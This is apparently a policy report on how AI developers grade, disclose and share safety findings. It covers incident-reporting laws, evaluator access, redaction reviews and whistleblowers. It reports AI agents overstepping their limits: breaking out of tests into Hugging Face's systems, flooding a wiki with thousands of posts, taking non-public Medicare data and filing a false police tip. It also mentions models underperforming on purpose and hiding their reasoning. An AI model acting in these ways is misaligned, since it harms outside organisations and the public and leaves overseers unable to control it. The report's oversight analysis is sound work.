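| Finding | Who needs it first | What a delay costs | When the tier should drop |
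|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaw | Whoever can fix it, then developers whose models may share it | Attackers may find it before the fix | When the fix works, or at a fixed deadline |
| Dangerous-ability result | The developer's safety staff and the officials who deal with that danger | The model may go on sale with too little protection | For the score, when safeguards work; for the outputs, much later or never |
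| Incident of misbehaviour | The people or organisations it affected | They can't check or repair their own systems | When they have closed the hole, or within weeks |
| Method that makes models safer | Every developer | Other models stay less safe than they could be | At once, unless it gives away a valuable training method |
| Failed safety method | Anyone who relies on the method | False confidence and wasted work | At once if no product depends on it, otherwise when a replacement is ready |

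Methods that make models safer are usually the easiest findings to assign to a sensitivity tier, because publishing them does far less harm than withholding them. A developer may still hesitate because rivals would benefit, or because an attacker who knows how a monitoring system works can try to evade it. The risk of evasion justifies withholding the system's exact settings, but rarely the general idea.

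Findings that a safety method failed are easy to neglect, because researchers get little credit for experiments that didn't work and a company may have advertised the method. But other developers need these findings. Anyone planning an open biological model, for example, should know how easily Wei and colleagues undid much of Evo 2's data filtering. If a product already depends on the failed method, its developer should handle the finding like a report of an exploitable flaw.

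### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It sorts these hazards partly by how the information causes harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the exact wording of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Learning that a certain kind of trick works may be enough for an attacker. An attention hazard can arise when someone draws attention to information, even if it is already public. For example, if a company announces that it is alarmed by one of hundreds of tricks on a forum, attackers learn which one to try.

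Bostrom also counts embarrassment as a hazard, although it can damage a reputation without putting anyone else at risk. This category is useful for reviewing labels on incident reports. A developer that can name only an embarrassment hazard has no safety reason to prevent publication.

The typology helps an editor decide which parts of a finding to cut, but not how to weigh the danger against the benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the information anyway. They argue that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more, but this may not be true in AI.

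Secrecy is also worth keeping for less time when attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding it each week. After 13 weeks, the chance that they have found it is 49% (1 − 0.95¹³), so secrecy protects only about half as much as it did at the start. Meanwhile, other developers have lost three months in which they could have fixed the same flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before companies ran chatbots for hundreds of millions of people on their own servers. A company that hosts its model can now update a filter for every user in an afternoon, which is quicker than waiting for people to install a software patch. Their warning therefore seems weaker for flaws in hosted safeguards, but it is still strong for open weights and for dangerous abilities that have no good defence.

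### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Biologists faced this choice in 2011. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

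This would have lowered the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September. It also required a way to send the missing details to the flu researchers and health officials who could use them, for instance to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. No such system existed, and creating one would have meant deciding who qualified in dozens of countries and stopping recipients from passing the details on.

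In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

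Full publication doesn't seem to have led to an attack, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, since few people had the laboratory or skill to attempt one. The more useful lesson is that a redacted paper needs a list of who may read the missing parts, preferably drawn up before any dispute begins. AI developers have begun to make such lists. Anthropic, for example, planned to show the redacted passages of a risk report to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

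### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies handle exploitable flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software. The company confirms it, writes a fix and sends it to users before both sides publish. A deadline keeps the company from stalling. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the company. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if it arrives in time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days.

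Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week, naming the product but leaving out technical details. AI developers could copy this. Early notice of a flaw lets customers take precautions and makes it harder for the developer to forget the problem.

As of August 2025, OpenAI did not commit to strict timelines for publishing flaws it found in other people's software. It would publish a flaw if the vendor gave permission, if there was credible evidence that attackers were using it, or if disclosure was essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. For flaws in its own products, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. That policy excludes "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), which researchers have to report through separate channels.

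A 90-day disclosure deadline works for software because the company can usually fix the flaw in time. An AI developer may be able to make a jailbreak harder without stopping it, and it can't repair copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. If the flaw is still unfixed on day 90, publishing everything gives attackers a working method. If the researcher never publishes, users won't know they are at risk and the developer is under less pressure to find a better defence. A reasonable compromise would be to publish on time which models have the flaw, how serious it is and what users can do, but hold back the working method. Someone outside the developer should then review that decision every 90 days, and the finding's sensitivity label should drop when people stop using the model or the method becomes public anyway.

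When a flaw affects several developers, the first company to fix it may reveal it to people who attack the others. The chip industry faced this risk with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero reported them in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. Outsiders worked out enough from software changes made before that date that the companies had to publish six days early. A shared publication date gives slower companies time to fix the flaw, but each extra participant makes a leak more likely.

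Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' AI systems often has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but recipients generally did not share reports by default. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one standardised report to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases. This would save researchers a lot of work. However, reports of an unfixed flaw should go first only to those who can repair it, and to public databases later.

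The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is meant to let developers warn one another directly. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see most of what they exchange, but in April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about competitors who copied their models by training on the models' answers, a practice that costs the three companies money.

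There is better public evidence for open disclosure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. By July 30, Anthropic had found and published three incidents of its own, and it encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

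### Legal duties to report incidents

California, New York and the EU have rules on the most serious incidents:

| Place | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | Injury or death after the theft of weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for imminent danger |
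| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Serious safety incidents, with rules that build on California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Serious incidents | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

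These rules give regulators confidential access first. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries. Confidentiality is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, but it may leave out the people who most need a warning. A regulator in Sacramento or Brussels won't necessarily tell a bank that an AI agent has entered its systems. Data breach laws may require the developer to tell the bank, depending on what the agent took.

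The definitions also miss a good deal of misbehaviour. In one 2026 case, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers made this public on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

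OpenAI publicly announced the Hugging Face break-in because it had classified it as a security incident. It did not announce the wiki incident, which it had classified as misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its developer's wishes. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code has the same gap, because the wiki posts were neither a clear security breach nor a serious harm. The posts were still informative, because agents that write thousands of unwanted posts on a forgotten website could do the same somewhere more important.

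### Delays in 2026

OpenAI published its own rules on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and up to twelve to publish those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, will take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

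The framework favours openness even when staff aren't sure an incident matters, which is an improvement on OpenAI's handling of the wiki. Any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to publish. But that appeal might not have helped with the wiki. According to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. An appeal to somebody outside management would be more useful in such a case.

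By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most of these dated from the late spring, and the company took months to find or publish them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest reports all concerned incidents in June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI may be finding and disclosing more recent cases faster, since the list already included one from October 6.

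The breach of an Australian government website shows where the time can go. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

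| Stage | Ended in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI found and recorded the breach | August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | September 10 | At least 29 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials heard about it | September 19 | 9 days |

According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew which system its agent had entered, and the agency could do nothing until it knew too. If OpenAI had met the EU Code's five-day limit for serious breaches, counting from August 12, it would have written by August 17. Its new framework would not necessarily have required that. Because the case involved a third party, it might have gone on the slowest track, which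 has no fixed deadline. The framework's deadlines are also for publication, so warning the victim needs a separate and much shorter deadline.

The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. This was consistent with OpenAI's policy of generally following the other organisation's procedure when it finds a flaw in outside software. But that procedure is meant for researchers who have found a flaw without exploiting it, and OpenAI's agent had already used this one to get in. A developer in that position should phone the agency's security team and tell the national cyber authority on the same day. The agency also needs a rule for passing such messages upwards, since its own staff and other officials were responsible for the last nine days of the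 delay.

Anthropic's false police tip followed a different pattern, in which most of the delay came before the company knew about the problem. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites local reporting that one of Anthropic's models submitted the tip, about an unsolved murder, to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. Anthropic did not discover this for more than two months. It told the police on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026), so it had known for less than three weeks of the 81 days since the tip. The tip reportedly diverted no police resources, but a more plausible one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

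A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten most of that delay, and it gives developers a slight reason not to look for problems. Regulators could also require developers to review the logs of any test with internet access within a set time, perhaps two weeks. OpenAI says it has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should help more than a tighter publication deadline.

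On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the behaviour into four categories. It names none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. This is a good use of two tiers, because the affected agencies can act on the full facts while the public learns what kind of thing went wrong. It also left the police free to identify themselves, which they did.

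Faster reports will contain more mistakes. Anthropic's July search missed a set of records in which the model had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR, and that it included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and published the correction on September 9. If it had published nothing until the complete search was finished, other developers would have had six fewer weeks to check their own tests.

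## Giving outside overseers access to restricted material

Besides the victims of an incident, several kinds of overseer need restricted material to do their jobs, but they rarely need the same material. On Tarnbrook's scale, overseers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see tier 1 material, have a work-related reason to see tier 2 and be named on a list to see tier 3.

| Overseer | What the job requires | What shuts the overseer out |
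|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Full risk reports, incident reports and the evidence behind them | Tier 3, unless the developer names an official, and laws that ask only for summaries |
| Independent evaluator | The model without its safeguards, details of those safeguards, and the developer's own test results | Tier 2, if the developer disputes the need, and tier 3 |
| Legislator | Pass marks, patterns of incidents, and enough detail to judge a particular failure | Tier 1 and above, for anything the legislator wants to debate in public |
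| Academic | A fixed version of the model, with data and methods that others can check | Tier 1 and above, for anything the academic wants to publish |
| Whistleblower | Usually just a lawful recipient for what they have already seen | Compartments that hide the problem, and contracts that forbid disclosure |

Confidentiality agreements suit regulators and evaluators, who can reach a useful conclusion without publishing all their evidence. They don't suit legislators, who have to persuade colleagues and voters, or academics, whose results count for little until others can repeat them. Academics also need the model to stay the same, but developers keep replacing their models. A developer could keep old versions available to researchers and give each one an identifier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest the identifier could be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about the model's design.

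Legislators who question evaluators may get incomplete answers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an internal rule that staff should base comments about developers only on public information. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Under a rule like METR's, a witness may be unable to answer a senator's question even if they know the answer. Agreements between developers and evaluators should therefore allow confidential briefings to legislative committees.

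### Graded access for evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels to fill this gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Gain in accuracy | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
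| AL1, "black-box" | Evaluators send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from a version without refusals | Finds obvious dangers and gives a rough upper limit on ability | Harmful answers, but little about the model's design |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, the probability of each token, and the responses of safety filters | Gives tighter estimates and finds abilities that prompting misses | Clues to the model's size and architecture, and ways past the filters |
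| AL3, "white-box" | Adds the model's internal values, custom training methods and direct access to the filters | Gives the best chance of finding hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model |

Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, lets evaluators measure a model's behavior more precisely with fewer queries. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 10% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers and asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of three percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9/100)), while one who sees the probabilities can read the 10% from a single query. The advantage is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning.

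The proposal also sorts non-public information into four groups, each with three grades of disclosure:

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics the developer excluded, and risky topics it kept | The share of risky data, and how much got past the filters | A full breakdown, and controlled searches of the datasets |
| Deployment set-up | The standing instructions and tools the model receives | Non-public settings for tools and sampling | The design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
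| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | A list of measures and known weaknesses | Filter designs, thresholds and error rates | Direct access to the filters, and the data used to train refusals |

Minimal disclosure helps evaluators decide what to test, substantial disclosure lets them interpret the results, and comprehensive disclosure lets them check the developer's claims against its records. A leak would do more harm at each step. For example, an evaluator who knows how much risky data got past a filter knows where to look, but a competitor couldn't build the dataset from that figure. A full description of the data pipeline might help both the evaluator and the competitor.

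Evaluators receive more than the names of the access levels suggest. The proposal describes AL1 as "minimal information", but its list for AL1 includes the design and performance of safety filters, which it elsewhere grades as substantial, the second-highest tier. This information belongs at AL1 because evaluators are expected to assess whether safeguards work under the EU Code. But a developer that agreed to "AL1" without reading the list could have to hand over more sensitive material than it expected. Contracts should therefore list the items that evaluators will receive.

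The EU Code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week, and SecureBio had about 16 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since seeing token probabilities reduces the number of queries an evaluator needs. Extra documents help much less because evaluators have little time to read them.

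The proposal calls AL2 "clearly within reach", which seems right because developers have already offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities on separate occasions. AL3 is more speculative because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model. The weights can stay on the developer's servers at every access level, which removes the simplest route to theft.

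### Hiding the model and the test from each other

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's own servers shows the developer every question. Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify such a promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

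Knowing the test can help a company pass it without improving the product. Volkswagen's cars used steering position, speed and other readings to recognise an official emissions test, and changed how their emission controls worked during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation therefore needs mutual privacy, with the developer able to hide its model and the evaluator its test. They consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that outsiders can't judge the tests' quality, but they answer that an accreditation body could approve the evaluators. The second is that developers know their own models best and can help. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more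 if it had known their approach. An evaluator could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and the developer's help by running its secret tests first and then discussing its methods with the developer, while holding back some questions for the next model.

A secure enclave could, in principle, protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides first agree on a program to run the test, and the chip signs a statement that it is running that program. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out.

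Existing technology falls well short of this. An early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only a fixed benchmark and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Enclaves also work poorly for tests in which people read each answer and adapt their next attempt, because the answers have to leave the enclave. The developer usually owns the machine, so it could exploit current chips' weak protection against physical attack.

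Developers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular model produced a score without revealing the model's weights. However, the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still show the developer the whole test, and the calculations need to become much more efficient for large models. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that the company running a model isn't recording an evaluator's questions.

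A trusted intermediary, such as a government testing body, could hold both the model and the test without any new technology. The developer would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would become an attractive target for thieves. An intermediary still seems the best choice for the most sensitive tests until enclaves improve.

### Rules on redaction

Most overseers never get inside the developer's systems and have to work from documents. California, New York and the EU each let developers cut sensitive passages from the versions they publish:

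| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with other laws | Essentially the same | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Public reasons for cuts | Required, as far as secrecy allows | Required, where possible | Not required |
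| Who keeps the full text | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer, with a copy for the EU's AI Office |

The California and New York laws have nearly identical rules on redactions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows only redactions that are "necessary" on one of the listed grounds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same duties in New York to give reasons for redactions and keep the full text, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists compliance with the law as one of the grounds.

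The EU Code requires less public disclosure but more disclosure to the regulator. Signatories publish only a summary of their risk reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They give the AI Office these reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. They also keep detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release.

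SB 53 doesn't give any official a routine right to read the unredacted text. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The five-year copy is therefore useful mainly after something has gone wrong. If a model contributed to a disaster in 2028, investigators could try to find out whether a passage cut in 2026 had contained a warning. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full text, which would expose any later change to the stored copy without revealing its contents.

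SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply to a developer that cut the one passage contradicting its conclusion, but someone would first have to discover the cut, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Developers have a different complaint about SB 53, which is that filing with the state could put them in breach of contract. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often hold other companies' secrets under non-disclosure agreements, but the right to redact covers only published documents. The risk seems modest, because the state asks for summaries and short incident statements and exempts both from its public records law.

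### Reviewers who read the full text

Outside reviewers with access to the full document can judge whether the redactions were fair. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report that October with an internal review and a review by METR, which had read the unredacted text.

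METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how much Anthropic cut from the report, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small and mostly concerned how Anthropic filters data, trains its models and changes them between generations. METR found them "justified on balance". At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had withheld about the differences between models.

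METR's questions seem to have been more useful than its access to the redacted passages. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for openly reasoning about misbehaviour. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure from any such penalty was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

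METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, which is reassuring but not strong evidence.

The next review covered the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for the company, and that the public would have learned little about the risk from them. But METR thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

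Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some of its answers led METR to drop or soften objections. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why the new model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier ones, but withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers of the review learn that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

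A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), covered Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The section had no redactions to judge because Anthropic had left much of the evidence out, and the review did not assess whether those omissions were appropriate. This exposed a larger gap, since a developer can avoid a review of its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report. Reviewers should ask for a list of the evidence behind each major claim, whether or not it appears in the text.

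The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked just as reassuring. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR privately that one participant had never directly answered the question.

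METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the model had been in public use without reports that it had automated any key field of research. METR had also relied on weeks of uneventful public use in its March review. Such use is reasonable evidence about an existing model, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

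### Reviewers who depend on the developer

METR carried out all three reviews, and few organisations could have replaced it. METR says it lacks the expertise to compare the risk of automated AI research with risks in fields such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. Specialists in those fields may need a security clearance to see a government test, and export rules can exclude foreign specialists. A company could therefore commission several good reviews without any one reviewer seeing all the important evidence.

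Developers also decide whether to have a review at all. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far assessors were involved with each new model, but it doesn't require a review. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators dropped third-party audits from the final New York law. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition. METR published reviews of two sections of that report in October and November.

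The agreements for the March and May reviews let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use that power, and METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. But a reviewer who knows that a company can veto publication has a reason to soften the findings, even if the company never threatens a veto.

METR negotiated better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the remaining limits. Each company could withdraw without public disclosure before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed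 these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR adds that it needed good relations with the companies, which affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Developers also give METR model access and tokens for its research, according to its website. A regulator with a legal right to the same information would have much less reason to hold back.

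Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator that works for several rivals could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. It is also a target for thieves. According to METR's list of updates, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Letting developers review drafts before publication can also catch accidental leaks. In March, Anthropic's review led METR to reword a passage that revealed too much about how training had changed between two models.

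METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating one of these models can see its answers. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because ruling out one company can help an outsider identify another.

These risks justify confidentiality agreements and a check for secrets before publication, but not a veto over the reviewer's conclusions. A company's withdrawal from an assessment is not a trade secret. An evaluator can also disclose what kind of material it has cut. Lucas Sato of METR did this for its GPT-5 evaluation, listing the cuts as details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. An accreditation body could further reduce developers' influence by keeping a list of approved reviewers and letting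 the regulator choose among them.

### Whistleblowers

Outside reviewers can ask only about problems they suspect, so they depend partly on employees to report the rest. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

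Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with directors each quarter. A director whom the employee accuses doesn't receive that report. These are fairly strong protections for the people they cover, but the coverage has four important gaps:

- Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous decision may be legal.
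- The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists, legislators or independent evaluators.
- A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into one agency's website would probably not qualify.
- The Act gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for classified work.

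Many of the people who could have noticed the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters were outside contractors rating the model's answers. They were among the people best placed to see that the filters were off, but they would probably not have counted as covered employees under the Act. In New York, legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became final.

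The developers' best argument for these limits is that a whistleblower may misjudge a danger or expose a secret that helps an attacker. An employee who sent a newspaper a working method for defeating a model's safeguards could cause the harm the employee feared. This risk is a good reason to send sensitive details to officials first, but a poor reason to protect only safety staff, because the attorney general can keep a contractor's report as confidential as a safety researcher's.

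The attorney general or the emergency office may pass employees' reports to legislators, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised annual summaries of employees' reports. A legislator could use those summaries to ask why several employees had raised similar concerns, without learning who they were or how to exploit the fault they reported.

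## Finding information that is protected too weakly

Employees and outside reviewers sometimes notice weak protection before information leaks, but most known cases were discovered only afterward. In some cases the label was too low or nobody enforced it, and in others the information leaked by a route that the label's rules didn't cover. An auditor needs to know which happened, because a stricter label won't help if staff already ignore the existing rules.

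### LLaMA and OpenAI's staff forum

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, for non-commercial use only, and approved applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Meta gave access only to approved researchers, but each one received a complete copy of the weights, and only the licence terms prohibited them from passing it on. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A restricted tier for weights is therefore hard to enforce unless researchers use the model on the developer's own servers.

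This leak seems to have done only modest harm. Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, that July, so the original label may even have been too strict. The same mistake with a much more capable model would do far more harm.

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI had given this information too low a sensitivity label. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024 and said the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. It believed that the intruder was a private individual and that no customer data had been taken.

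The sensitive facts were in ordinary conversation, so guarding the weights more closely would not have protected them. RAND's separate security levels for algorithmic insights are meant to cover this kind of information.

### The case against Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

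Google was right to label the files confidential, since a jury later accepted that they contained trade secrets, but it enforced the label poorly. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google searched Ding's network history in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. The history showed the uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier.

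In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the trade-secret counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups.

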